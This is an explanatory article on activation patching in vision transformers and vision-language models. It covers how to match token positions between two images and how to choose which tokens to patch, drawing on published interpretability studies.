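# Matching Positions and Choosing Patch Sets in Vision Transformer Interventions

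## Vision transformers and activation patching

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network carry the information behind an output. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of the internal values (activations) from one run into the other, and observes how the output changes. Researchers developed most of the practice on language models and have since applied it to image networks, including the vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and processes them much as a language model processes words. Matching positions between two inputs is usually harder with images than with sentences. An experimenter can write two sentences so that corresponding words are in the same positions, but two photographs of dogs will seldom have the ear in the same square.

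### From an image to a sequence of tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches, each $P$ pixels on a side. An image 224 pixels on a side gives 7 × 7 = 49 patches when $P$ is 32, and 14 × 14 = 196 when $P$ is 16. A trained linear map turns the pixel values of each patch (768 numbers for a 16-pixel colour patch) into a vector of fixed length, called a patch token. The token keeps its place in the sequence through all the layers. Its grid index is the row and column of its patch, which don't depend on what the image shows.

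The model places one more vector, the class token, in front of the patch tokens. It starts from the same learned values for every image, so it initially contains no information about the image. Over the layers, it takes in information from the patch tokens, and a small classifier then predicts the image's class from the final class token alone.

Each layer has two parts. With $z_{\ell-1}$ for the whole set of token vectors that enters layer $\ell$, and leaving out a normalisation step, the layer computes

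$$z'_\ell = \text{Attention}(z_{\ell-1}) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \text{MLP}(z'_\ell) + z'_\ell .$$

The attention part mixes information across tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. To update token $n$, it compares the query of $n$ with the key of every token $m$, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted average of the values to token $n$. The MLP, a small two-layer network, then processes each token separately. Because both parts add their results to the token's vector, that vector is a running sum over the layers, called the residual stream. An experimenter can replace this vector at some layer, or only what one part of a layer adds to it.

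Attention is global from the first layer on, so a patch token in a middle layer may contain content from distant parts of the image, but it keeps some connection with its own square. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model to predict a patch token's position from its final vector alone. For ordinary patch tokens of a large model, the predicted position was exactly right in 41.7% of cases. How local the tokens remain depends on the model and its training. In *DINOv3*, a report on a family of self-supervised vision models, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that the patch tokens of their largest model grew steadily more similar to the class token during training.

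Darcet and colleagues also introduced register tokens. A register token is a learned vector, independent of the image, that the model adds to the sequence after turning the patches into tokens and discards at the output. Register tokens can hold global information that large models otherwise tend to store in a few high-norm patch tokens. DINOv3 has four, as does the version of its predecessor, DINOv2, that Siméoni and colleagues compare it with. A DINOv3 model with 16-pixel patches therefore has 1 + 4 + 196 = 201 tokens for a 224-pixel image, and only the 196 patch tokens have a grid index. Code that doesn't account for the four register tokens will copy from the wrong patches without raising an error.

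Attention by itself ignores token order, so the model needs a separate signal for position. With learned absolute position embeddings, the model has one trained vector for each grid index and adds it to the patch token at that index once, before the first layer. From then on, the token's vector contains both position and content, mixed together.

Two-dimensional rotary embeddings add nothing to the token; at every attention layer they rotate its query and key by angles proportional to its row and column. When attention compares two tokens, the two rotations combine so that only the offset between the grid indices affects the score, which Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, write as

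$$\text{Re}\left[q_n k_m^* \, e^{i(\theta^x (x_n - x_m) + \theta^y (y_n - y_m))}\right],$$

where $x$ and $y$ are column and row and the $\theta$ are rotation frequencies.

The effect of moving a token vector from one grid index to another depends on how the model encodes position. In a model with absolute embeddings, the vector keeps a trace of its old position. In a rotary model, the later layers apply the rotation for the new position, although the vector's content may still reflect its old surroundings. DINOv2 uses learned absolute embeddings and DINOv3 uses rotary ones, so the same replacement may have different effects in the two models.

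### Activation patching step by step

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. The method copies activations from a source run into a target run.

1. Choose two images that differ in the respect of interest, and an output to measure.
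2. Run the model on the source image and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the target image and record the output.
4. Run the model on the target image again. Up to the chosen layer this run is identical to the one before. At that layer, overwrite the activations at the chosen positions with the stored ones.
5. Let the remaining layers compute from the altered state, and record the new output.
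6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for other positions and layers.

The choice of images determines what the experiment can find, because swapping activations that are the same in both runs changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Pairing it with a prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, whereas pairing it with an Italian version of the same sentence locates the parts that deal with language. Similarly, pairing a colour photograph with its greyscale copy would mainly locate the parts that deal with colour.

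Step 6 takes a lot of compute, since a sweep over 196 patch tokens and 12 layers requires 2,352 runs for a single pair of images. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposes estimating all these effects at once from gradients, with two forward passes and one backward pass. He finds the estimate decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. A whole patch token is a large activation, so the estimate is least accurate for the replacements that matter most here.

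As the output to measure, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to its possible answers before it converts them into probabilities. Call this difference $M$. The restored effect puts the result of a replacement on a common scale:

$$\text{restored effect} = \frac{M_{\text{after replacement}} - M_{\text{target}}}{M_{\text{source}} - M_{\text{target}}} .$$

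A value of 0 means the replacement had no effect, and 1 means the output switched fully to that of the source run. The ratio can fall outside this range. It is negative if the replacement pushes the output away from the source, and it becomes unstable if the two runs give nearly the same output before the replacement. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of models that read values off bar charts, uses the same formula without clipping and checks that no example has a denominator close to zero. Its $M$ is a difference of log-probabilities, each summed over all the tokens of an answer, because a number can take up several tokens.

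### The two directions

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a colour photograph of a deer but labels the greyscale copy a cat. Let $M$ be the deer logit minus the cat logit, with invented values of +3 for the colour image (the clean input) and −1 for the greyscale image (the corrupted input). The experimenter replaces the activations of the patch tokens on the animal's body at some middle layer. The restoring direction puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and the corrupting direction does the reverse. Suppose $M$ ends at +2 in both cases.

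| Direction | Source run | Target run | $M$ after replacement | Restored effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring | colour (+3) | greyscale (−1) | +2 | (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75 |
| Corrupting | greyscale (−1) | colour (+3) | +2 | (2 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.25 |

Restoring colour information at these positions recovers three quarters of the gap, but removing it produces only a quarter of it, which could happen if other positions carry the same evidence. Heimersheim and Nanda call these interventions denoising and noising. They explain that denoising tests whether the activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, while noising tests whether they are necessary for it.

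They also warn of a false positive. If a replacement merely damaged the greyscale run until the deer and cat logits were equal, $M$ would be 0 and the restored effect would be (0 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.25, even if the copied activations contained no information about deer. Looking at the two logits separately exposes such cases.

Activation patching can use two runs on undamaged images. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compares runs in which the image (a blue strawberry) conflicts with general knowledge (strawberries are red). The model's answer follows the image in one run and general knowledge in the other, and the paper patches activations in both directions. "Source" and "target" are safer terms here, because "clean" and "corrupted" fit only when one image is a damaged version of the other.

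### Image tokens inside a language model

A vision-language model answers written questions about images. Its vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, turns the image into patch tokens. A small trained network, called the projection, maps these tokens to the language model's vector length. The language model receives the projected image tokens and the question tokens as one sequence. Its attention layers mix information from the two, and the output at the last position gives the first token of the answer.

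A vision-language model has more places to intervene than a classifier: the encoder layers, the projected image tokens, and the language-model layers, where image content may already have moved into the text tokens. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* replaces the projected image tokens, then single language-model layers, then windows of two or four adjacent layers. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) similarly starts with the state just before the language model and then goes layer by layer, using a second image in which two objects have swapped places.

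Replacing activations at the last token only, as is common in language models, does not always work in models that process images. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) did this in nine vision-language models, with 100 samples each, and 90 to 98% of the outputs stayed the same. Replacing the full sequence had a large effect, but that contrast alone is limited evidence, because overwriting every token's state at one layer forces all later layers to repeat the source run. The results by token type are more informative. Replacing only the text tokens flipped 0 to 2% of answers, whereas in the three larger models of the comparison, replacing only the image tokens reproduced the full effect.

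### Sentences line up and photographs do not

Nanda's standard text example uses two sentences in which John and Mary go to a store and one hands a bag to the other. The sentences differ only in the giver's name, and the model has to supply the receiver's. He replaces the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only replacements at the changed name have an effect, and around layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final position. This result is interpretable because position $n$ plays the same grammatical role in both sentences.

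Researchers take care to keep token positions matched between prompts. Zhang and Nanda build their prompt pairs by replacing key words with similar ones that have the same number of tokens, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) corrupted prompts in four ways, but used only word replacement and misspelling for activation patching in pretrained models. Deleting words or inserting irrelevant sentences would have shifted the position of every later token.

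In text, a mismatch usually shows up as a difference in length. In a vision transformer, two photographs of 224 by 224 pixels always produce the same number of tokens, so the replacement runs whether it copies activations from an ear onto an ear or from a piece of sky onto a paw.

Averaging over many images creates a further problem. *Activation Patching in Vision Transformers*, a student project on the blog of an MIT deep-learning course, restored colour activations in greyscale copies of 1,000 small photographs. Grid positions matched within each pair, since both images showed the same scene, but not across pairs. Row 3, column 5 might hold an antler in one photograph and a car door in the next, so an average for that position would mean little. The project therefore replaced all the image tokens together and compared only layers, so it could not show where in the image the colour information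 was.

Every activation patching experiment on images uses a correspondence map and a patch set, even when its description mentions neither. The correspondence map specifies which source position supplies the activation for each target position. One option is to copy between equal grid indices, which suits the deer and its greyscale copy far better than two different photographs of deer. The patch set is the set of token positions where one intervention replaces activations, from a single patch token to the whole sequence, and it can change the result. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), replacing only the tokens on coloured squares left the answers of three models unchanged, while replacing whole strips of the image flipped them.

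## What it means for positions in two images to correspond

A correspondence map can follow at least four rules. Grid-index matching pairs row 3, column 5 of one image with the same position in the other, whatever the two images show there. Object or part matching pairs the tokens on a cup with the tokens on the same cup, or one dog's left ear with another dog's left ear. Role matching pairs things that have the same place in an arrangement, such as the leftmost of three squares, even if the squares differ in colour and stand in different parts of the image. Feature matching compares the token vectors and pairs each target token with the most similar source token.

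For a photograph and its greyscale copy, the four rules give practically the same map. The same is true in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which studies models given damaged images and uses the undamaged version of each image as the source. If an object is in a different place in the two images, the rules give different maps, so the choice of rule changes which intervention the experiment performs.

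### An object that moves two columns

In this example, each image is divided into a 7 × 7 grid, with rows and columns numbered from 0. The source image shows a red cup on a plain table. The cup covers rows 3 and 4 of columns 1 and 2. In the target image, the cup is blue and stands two columns further right, in columns 3 and 4. The experimenter replaces activations at an early layer, where each token still mainly describes its own square. Row 3 then looks as follows, with dots marking plain table, and row 4 is identical.

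| Row 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source image | · | red | red | · | · | · | · |
| Target image | · | · | · | blue | blue | · | · |
| Copy columns 1–2 to columns 1–2 | · | red | red | blue | blue | · | · |
| Copy columns 3–4 to columns 3–4 | · | · | · | · | · | · | · |
| Copy columns 1–4 to columns 1–4 | · | red | red | · | · | · | · |
| Copy columns 1–2 to columns 3–4 | · | · | · | red | red | · | · |

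Copying by index at the source cup's position adds a second cup to the target run. Copying at the target cup's position removes the target's cup, because the source has only table there. The evidence for "blue" then drops, but it would drop just as much if the source image had never contained a cup, so the drop doesn't depend on the source cup being red. Copying by index at both positions moves the cup and changes its colour at the same time.

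Only the replacement in the last row of the table changes the cup's colour without moving the cup. It uses an object map, in which target position $(r, c)$ takes its activation from source position $(r, c-2)$. If both cups were blue, any change in the output would have to come from differences in position or surroundings that the copied vectors contain.

### Half a patch, a larger object and a missing one

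Moving an object by whole patches is the easiest case for an object map, because every source token has exactly one counterpart.

| Rule | Moved half a patch | Enlarged from 2 × 2 to 3 × 3 tokens | Removed from the target image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid index | Cup lands partly on cup, partly on table | Cup tokens cover part of the larger cup | Cup tokens land on table and put the cup back |
| Object or part | No single source token fits | Four tokens must supply nine | No position to receive the cup |
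| Role | Holds for the cup, undefined for its tokens | Holds for the cup, undefined for its tokens | May pass to another object |
| Features | Two partial matches | Several target tokens share a source token | Still returns a match for every token |

The half-patch problem starts at the input. Split the linear map that produces patch tokens into $E_L$, which acts on the left half of a patch, and $E_R$, which acts on the right half. An object one patch wide, with left half $a$ and right half $b$, gives the token

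$$t = E_L a + E_R b .$$

Shift the object right by half a patch, and with background $u$ and $v$ on either side the model produces two tokens instead:

$$t_1 = E_L u + E_R a, \qquad t_2 = E_L b + E_R v .$$

The left half of the object now passes through $E_R$ and the right half through $E_L$. Neither new token equals $t$, and in general neither does their sum or average. A cup two tokens wide would cover three columns after the same shift. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023), which studies networks whose output should move along with the input, traces a similar failure to the fixed grid on which some models select neighbouring tokens to merge.

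Trained models may handle objects that are not aligned with the patch grid better than an experimenter's map does. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) compared objects that fitted the grid exactly (4 × 4 tokens in one model, 2 × 2 in another) with objects that could fall anywhere. Aligning the objects did not improve how well vision transformers learned to judge whether two objects were the same. The models can evidently combine information about an object from an irregular set of tokens, but this does not establish which token in one image should replace which token in the other.

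When an object is enlarged, it covers more tokens, so its tokens no longer match the original ones one to one. Each token of a 2 × 2 cup contains one of the cup's corners, but the centre token of a 3 × 3 cup contains none. Nearest-neighbour scaling, which maps target row $u$ to source row $\lfloor 2u/3 \rfloor$ and does the same for columns, would use the top-left source token for four of the nine target positions and the bottom-right one for only one. The number of tokens an object covers can also differ within one model. In *The Dual Mechanisms*, a coloured square covers 4 × 4 tokens in the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, but 2 × 2 in its language model, because the model merges neighbouring tokens in between.

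One way around the mismatch is to treat the object as a unit. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) averaged the attention keys over the four tokens of each object in Qwen2-VL-7B. They then took the difference between these averages at two places and averaged it over many images, which removes features specific to any one object and leaves a vector representing the change of place. Adding this vector to the keys of one object and subtracting it from those of another made the model report the other object's colour. Success rates ranged from 93 to 99% in layers 21 to 28, but the same edit worked far less well in earlier layers or in all layers at once. The method fits the role rule and works for objects with any number of tokens, but averaging loses the distinction between parts of an object, such as the cup's handle and its rim.

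Matching by role can fail when an object is missing. If the leftmost of three squares disappears, the middle square becomes the leftmost, and a map based on order pairs it with the wrong object. Matching by features can also fail, because some source token is always the most similar, even if the object is absent and the best match is a shadow on the table.

Feature matching can also unintentionally match tokens by their grid position. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) shows from the attention equations that only position can distinguish the tokens of two identical patches. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) shuffled the contents of the patches, so that neighbouring tokens no longer showed neighbouring parts of the image, and correlated the similarity of two tokens with their closeness on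 the grid. The rank correlation was 0.76 early in a supervised model with absolute embeddings and 0.95 a third of the way through a DINOv3 model with rotary embeddings. They measured tokens within one image, but position would also affect a nearest-feature search between two images, and some of the matches it finds may simply be tokens at the same grid position.

### What a token takes with it from one index to another

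Suppose the experimenter copies a source token from index $i$ to index $j$. In a model with absolute embeddings, the input token at index $i$ is the sum of the embedded pixels $c_i$ and the position vector $p_i$:

$$x_i^0 = E c_i + p_i .$$

Copied to $j$ before the first layer, it brings $p_i$ along. The target run then has two tokens with the position vector of $i$ and none with that of $j$. Adding the difference of the two position vectors repairs this completely:

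$$x_i^0 + p_j - p_i = E c_i + p_j ,$$

which is exactly the token the model would have computed for the same pixels at $j$.

After $\ell$ layers the token also contains the updates $u_i^k$ that attention and the MLP added in each layer $k$. Skip connections carry the position vector forward through this sum, a decomposition that *Position Embedding Needs an Independent Layer Normalization* (2022) also derives. The same correction now gives

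$$x_i^\ell + p_j - p_i = E c_i + p_j + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} u_i^k .$$

The model computed each $u_i^k$ from a vector that contained $p_i$ and from the tokens around $i$ in the source image. If $u_j^k$ is the update the same pixels would have received at $j$ if their surroundings had moved with them, the remaining error is $\sum_k (u_i^k - u_j^k)$. This sum is empty at the input and generally nonzero after that, so the correction is exact only before the first layer.

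Mannes and colleagues tested how much the position information in a token matters. In three classifiers with absolute embeddings, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. About 20 of its 3,840 features responded to particular rows or columns, whatever the image showed. Replacing these features early in the model with those from the same index in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Exchanging them between indices of the same image lowered it by 24 to 31 points more. In one model, accuracy fell from 81.2% to 80.8% in the first case and to 56.0% in the second.

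Tokens retain information about their position better in some models than in others. Mannes and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of four models with absolute embeddings. From the second block's output, it predicted a token's exact grid index almost without error in all four. By the last block, its accuracy was 8% in a supervised model, 69% in the self-supervised model DINO and 91% in a model trained with another method, SAM. The original position of a token moved late in the SAM model is therefore much easier to decode than that of a token moved late in the supervised model.

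With rotary embeddings, only the offset between two tokens enters the attention score. For a vector $h$ moved to $j$, the score with a token at index $m$ therefore depends on $m-j$, and the old index drops out. Before the first layer, when $h = E c_i$, the move is exact and needs no correction. Later, however, the vector is

$$h = E c_i + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big( \sum_m a_{im}^k W_V^k x_m^{k-1} + \text{MLP}_i^k \Big),$$

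where $W_V^k$ turns a token into its value vector and the attention weights $a_{im}^k$ came from rotations by $m-i$. They determined which source tokens contributed and how much. The content therefore reflects position $i$, and there is no fixed vector to subtract.

How much a moved token reflects its original position $i$ depends on where $i$ was. Mannes and colleagues found that rotary models get absolute position largely from the image border, where a token has neighbours on one side only. After four blocks, probes for row and column were right 95 to 100% of the time at the border and 14 to 56% of the time at the centre. Moving a token from the edge of an image to its middle is therefore likely to introduce a stronger contradiction than moving it within the interior.

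Later layers can overwrite some of this. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in only the first six blocks, the remaining blocks rebuilt 50 to 71% of the lost spatial structure. The absolute models showed no comparable recovery after their positional features were removed. A rotary model might similarly write position $j$ into a moved token, but the experiment removed positional information rather than supplying a wrong position.

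In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited the position code of vision-language models without moving any activations. They kept every pixel in place and gave each patch the column number it would have in a mirror image, $w' = W - 1 - w$ on a grid $W$ columns wide. For rotary embeddings they recomputed the rotations from $w'$, and for absolute embeddings they reordered the table of position vectors. In three models, questions about left and right then received the same answer as for a truly flipped image in 84 to 93% of cases. Some answers changed only because the edit disrupted the model, since the questions had two possible answers and shifting the code by half the grid also changed 78 to 84% of the answers on a selected subset.

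In the rotary model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirroring the columns only in the last of 32 blocks produced 76% of the full effect. So if a token moves to $j$ before that block, the rotation for $j$ may matter more than the traces of $i$ in the token's content. Models that use both kinds of embedding, such as Qwen3-VL, have both problems.

Mannes and colleagues also copied whole sets of activations from a run on an intact image into a run with shuffled patch contents. In the absolute model, activations from a different image, aligned by grid index, restored the link between closeness and similarity as well as activations from the same image did (correlations of 0.73 and 0.72). Shuffling the source positions reduced the correlation to 0.26. But the aligned activations from the different image lowered accuracy from 48.3% to 0.6%, so matching by grid index had preserved position but replaced the content.

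### Absolute and ordinal position

So far "position" has meant a location on the grid, but the role rule depends on an object's order among other objects. Location and order usually change together, and *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment designed to separate them. Each image shows a row of three equally spaced coloured squares, shifted left or right. The rightmost square in the left-shifted layout occupies the same place as the leftmost square in the right-shifted one, so you can't tell from the grid index alone whether a square there is leftmost or rightmost.

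The experimenters trained linear probes at each layer of two vision encoders to label the square tokens as left, middle or right. Gemma 3's encoder uses absolute position embeddings and Qwen2-VL's uses rotary ones. They used 90 images for training and 30 for testing. They trained one set of probes on both layouts, so the shared location appeared under conflicting labels. They trained another set on the left-shifted layout only and tested it on the right-shifted one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent; chance is 33.

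| Encoder layer | Gemma 3, both layouts | Gemma 3, new layout | Qwen2-VL, both layouts | Qwen2-VL, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8 | 0 | 22.6 | 17 |
| 5 | 92.4 | 1 | 81.3 | 48 |
| 10 | 99.3 | 2 | 99.9 | 49 |
| 15 | 99.6 | 10 | 99.4 | 36 |
| 20 | 98.0 | 8 | 99.2 | 59 |
| 25 | 94.7 | 9 | 98.4 | 60 |
| 30 | – | – | 99.9 | 33 |

Location alone could produce Gemma's 80.8% accuracy at layer 0, so that result may not reflect early knowledge of order. The two layouts together have five locations. A probe using only location could label four of them correctly and the shared one correctly half the time, for an accuracy of five sixths, or 83%. Accuracy above that requires information about the other squares, and both encoders exceed it by layer 10. The probability that the probes gave to the correct label at the shared location also rose with depth. In Qwen2-VL, whose input tokens have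 no position information, accuracy starts below chance and rises over successive attention layers.

The failure on the new layout shows that location is encoded too. Within a single layout, location and order predict the labels equally well, and nothing in the training favours either. A probe that had learned order would have transferred perfectly. Gemma's probes almost never did, so they must have relied largely on location. The evidence for Qwen2-VL is less clear, because a probe based on location would mislabel the shared square but could still label the other two correctly, for an accuracy of up to 67%.

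A probe shows what a simple classifier can extract from an activation, but not where that information came from or whether the model uses it. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in a classifier with both kinds of embedding. A probe then found the exact grid index slightly more often than in the intact model (88.6% against 85.1%), while classification accuracy fell from 80.5% to 37.4%. A probe's success at the shared location also does not show what form the information takes. The probe could be reading an explicit "leftmost" code or a trace of other squares somewhere to the right.

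*The Dual Mechanisms* replaced activations to find out what the model uses. The source image was a mirrored version of the target image. In one example, the target has red, green and blue squares at 0, 1 and 2 steps to the right of the centre, and the source has them at 0, 1 and 2 steps to the left. The model must name the colour of the rightmost square, which is blue in the target. The experimenters replaced the activations in the strips of tokens around the target's red and blue squares with those from the strips around the source squares of the same colour, and left green unchanged.

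| | Red | Green | Blue | Rightmost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target image before replacement | 0 | 1 | 2 | blue |
| After replacement, by location | 0 | 1 | −2 | green |
| After replacement, by order | right | middle | left | red |

The colour at each place in the sequence stays the same, so only the position information in the copied tokens can change the answer. The answer should become green if that information is location and red if it is order. Both answers gained substantial probability, which suggests that the encoder's output contains both kinds of position. The published probabilities are averages over 100 image pairs, so they don't show whether the model divided its probability between the two answers on each pair or followed location on some pairs and order on others. For vertical arrangements in Gemma, however, replacing the encoder's output left the answer unchanged.

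The result also confirms that a token can carry its old position into the language model. That model assigns its own position numbers to the places in the sequence, and the replacement did not change them. Cui and colleagues found that these numbers had almost no effect on answers about left and right in the models they tested. Mirroring the numbers changed at most 2.8% of the answers that had been correct on both the original and the flipped image.

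To isolate position information that arises inside the language model, the experimenters removed the encoder's information about order. They took each square's tokens from an image with only a square of that colour, in the middle, and the background tokens from an empty image. When they then repeated the mirrored replacement on language-model layers, the answer based on order received nearly all the probability and the one based on location very little. An object map that matches red to red can therefore transfer both order and location from the encoder, but mostly order from the language model. Word tokens may also contain position. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found location signals attached to the activations of object words. A map between image positions would not move these signals.

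## Matching positions when an object moves

When an object covers different squares in the two images, an experimenter has five options: make images in which nothing moves, locate the object's tokens in each image with a mask, pair objects by their role in the task, pair tokens by the similarity of their vectors, or replace only tokens whose positions don't need matching. These methods need different information about the images and fail in different cases, and many experiments combine two of them.

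### Images in which nothing moves

If the source and target images differ only inside a known region, copying between the same grid indices is correct at every position, and the patch set is the tokens that cover that region.

For photographs, this requires an editing procedure that changes one thing and leaves the rest alone. In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) built such a procedure for vision-language models.

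1. Take a yes/no question about a photograph, such as "Is the shirt blue?", and have a language model rewrite it with one property, object or relation changed.
2. Find the region in question from a bounding box, and trace its outline with a segmentation model.
3. Have an inpainting model, which redraws part of an image, change that region to fit the new question.
4. Inspect the results by hand. About 10% of the edits failed or changed something outside the region, and Wang and colleagues discarded them.
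5. Keep only the cases in which the model answers correctly on the original photograph and wrongly on the edited one.
6. Record the indices of the tokens that the edit changed. At these indices, put the activations from the original photograph into the run on the edited one, layer by layer.

They scored each layer $l$ by the average gain in the correct answer's logit,

$$s(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(\hat{\ell}_n^{\,l} - \tilde{\ell}_n\right),$$

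where $\tilde{\ell}_n$ is the logit for question $n$ in the edited run and $\hat{\ell}_n^{\,l}$ the same logit after the replacement. This score lacks the denominator of the restored effect, so a gain of 1 could be full recovery on one question and a small part of the gap on another.

Wang and colleagues applied the method to LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP with questions sampled from a set of 12,647. They conclude that both models process visual information in layers 0 to 5 of the language model, combine it with the text in layers 6 to 15 and rely mainly on the question tokens after that.

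To test whether the edits were local, they compared the original and edited photographs using LLaVA's image encoder. For questions about colour, the cosine similarity of the two global image vectors was 0.92 after a local edit, 0.69 after a diffusion model had redrawn the image, and 0.60 after masking. A high value means that the image as a whole changed little, but tokens outside the edited region may still have changed because attention in the encoder spreads the effect of the edit. Patching only the edited indices leaves those other changes in place.

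The method has trouble with the set's 1,950 questions about spatial relations. The editing tool has to move the cat to change the answer to "Is the cat to the left of the sofa?" Copying by grid index then moves the cat back, as it did with the cup in the earlier example, so it doesn't separate the cat's appearance from its location.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of separate images that differ in one labelled concept, though their backgrounds may also vary. One pair shows a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. The question includes both answers, as in "Is this person feeling happy or angry?"

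Their method doesn't need a spatial map because it replaces activations only at text tokens. In BLIP, they use the token of the correct answer where it appears in the question. In LLaVA, they also use the "Assistant:" token at the end of the prompt. The question is the same in both runs, so its tokens line up without matching.

The choice of text token matters a great deal. In LLaVA, replacing the output of a single attention head at the answer word changed the logit difference by an average of at most 0.016. At "Assistant:", the average change reached 0.4 for some heads.

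This design cannot show where in the image the information was, and it can fail to separate an object from its surroundings. If goats in the data usually stand on hillsides and puppies on carpets, a text token may carry information about the hillside, which is itself evidence for "goat". Wang and colleagues make a similar objection to image pairs that differ in more than the intended concept.

Golovanevsky and colleagues found some evidence that background differences did not produce their main pattern. They made a second set of pairs by inpainting, which kept more of the image the same, and the effects in BLIP were distributed over layers in much the same way. Adding random noise to the image instead gave a different pattern, with an effect only in the last MLP layers.

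### From a mask to a set of tokens

If the object does move, an outline of it in each image identifies its tokens.

1. Take the outline from the program that drew the image, from the dataset's annotations or from a segmentation model.
2. For each patch, compute the share of its pixels inside the outline. If the share reaches a threshold, add the token to the object's set.
3. Find the top-left corner of each set, $(r_s, c_s)$ in the source and $(r_t, c_t)$ in the target. Pair target token $(r, c)$ with source token $(r - r_t + r_s,\; c - c_t + c_s)$.
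4. If the two sets have different sizes, leave out tokens without a partner, resample the source set or pool it.

The coverage threshold can change how many patches it selects for the same object. Suppose patches are 16 pixels wide and a cup is 48 pixels wide. In the source image, the cup runs from pixel 32 to pixel 80 and fills columns 2, 3 and 4. In the target, it runs from pixel 72 to pixel 120, so it fills columns 5 and 6 and covers half of columns 4 and 7. A threshold of 0.5 selects four columns in the target and a threshold of 0.6 selects two, so changing the threshold cannot match the three columns selected in the source.

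Experimenters who draw their own images can avoid this. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied vision transformers that judge whether two objects are the same. They drew each object, about 28 pixels wide, inside a single patch for models with 32-pixel patches and across a 2 × 2 block of patches for models with 16-pixel patches. The objects appeared in different blocks from image to image and shifted by a few pixels within a block, but the number of tokens on an object never changed.

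In Lepori and colleagues' experiments, each object covered 2 × 2 tokens. When they tested their intervention, they matched tokens by their position within the object, so the top-right target token received its activation from the top-right source token. During training, however, they shuffled the four source tokens, and the top-right target token might receive its activation from the bottom-left source token. An intervention can succeed with shuffled tokens only if all four contain the information it copies. The published accuracies come from tests with aligned tokens, so they don't show how much accuracy would drop if the source tokens were shuffled.

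When the sets differ in size, the experimenter can copy only the average. With $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ for the mean activations of the source and target sets, each target token $h_j$ becomes

$$h_j' = h_j + \bar{s} - \bar{t} .$$

This transfers what the source tokens share, such as the cup's colour, while each target token keeps its own difference from the average. Like averaging the attention keys, it loses the differences between the source cup's parts.

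Masks also fail where objects overlap. If a hand holds the cup, some patches show both, and their tokens contain information about both. Copying these tokens with the cup also copies information about the hand, while leaving them out loses some information about the cup.

### Pairing by role

An outline shows which tokens cover an object, but not which object in the other image should receive its activations. The experimenter can pair objects by role, using a hypothesis about how the model does the task. They list the quantities the task requires, find the tokens that should carry each quantity in both images, and predict what the model should answer if one quantity changes.

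For the same-or-different task, the hypothesis is that the model extracts the shape and colour of each object, compares the shapes, compares the colours, and answers "same" only if both comparisons succeed. Lepori and colleagues tested this with distributed alignment search, a method that looks for the part of an activation vector that represents one quantity. It learns a rotation $R$ of the vector and a mask $m$ of zeros and ones, and replaces only the rotated coordinates where the mask is one:

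$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{target}} + m\odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big] .$$

Training adjusts $R$ and $m$ so that the replacement produces the predicted answer as often as possible. Each layer has one training run for colour and another for shape.

In one kind of trial, the target image shows two objects that differ only in colour, say orange and brown, so the correct answer is "different". A source image contains a brown object. The experimenters copy the colour part of the brown object's tokens into the orange object's tokens, wherever the two objects are in their images, and the answer should become "same". The correct answer for the source image is also "different", so if the intervention copied the source run's answer instead of the colour, the answer would stay "different".

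In models pretrained with CLIP, which learns from images paired with captions, this worked in the early layers for both colour and shape. From layer 5 on, accuracy was at chance or below. DINOv2 gave similar results, while the other pretrained models separated the two properties less clearly. Replacing the same tokens in later layers fails because the model has already reached a later stage of the comparison. Attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6, and after that the object tokens attend almost only to the background.

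Lepori and colleagues also repeated the intervention but copied from the wrong object in the source image. Accuracy was no better than chance, so the copied colour must belong to a particular object rather than to the image as a whole.

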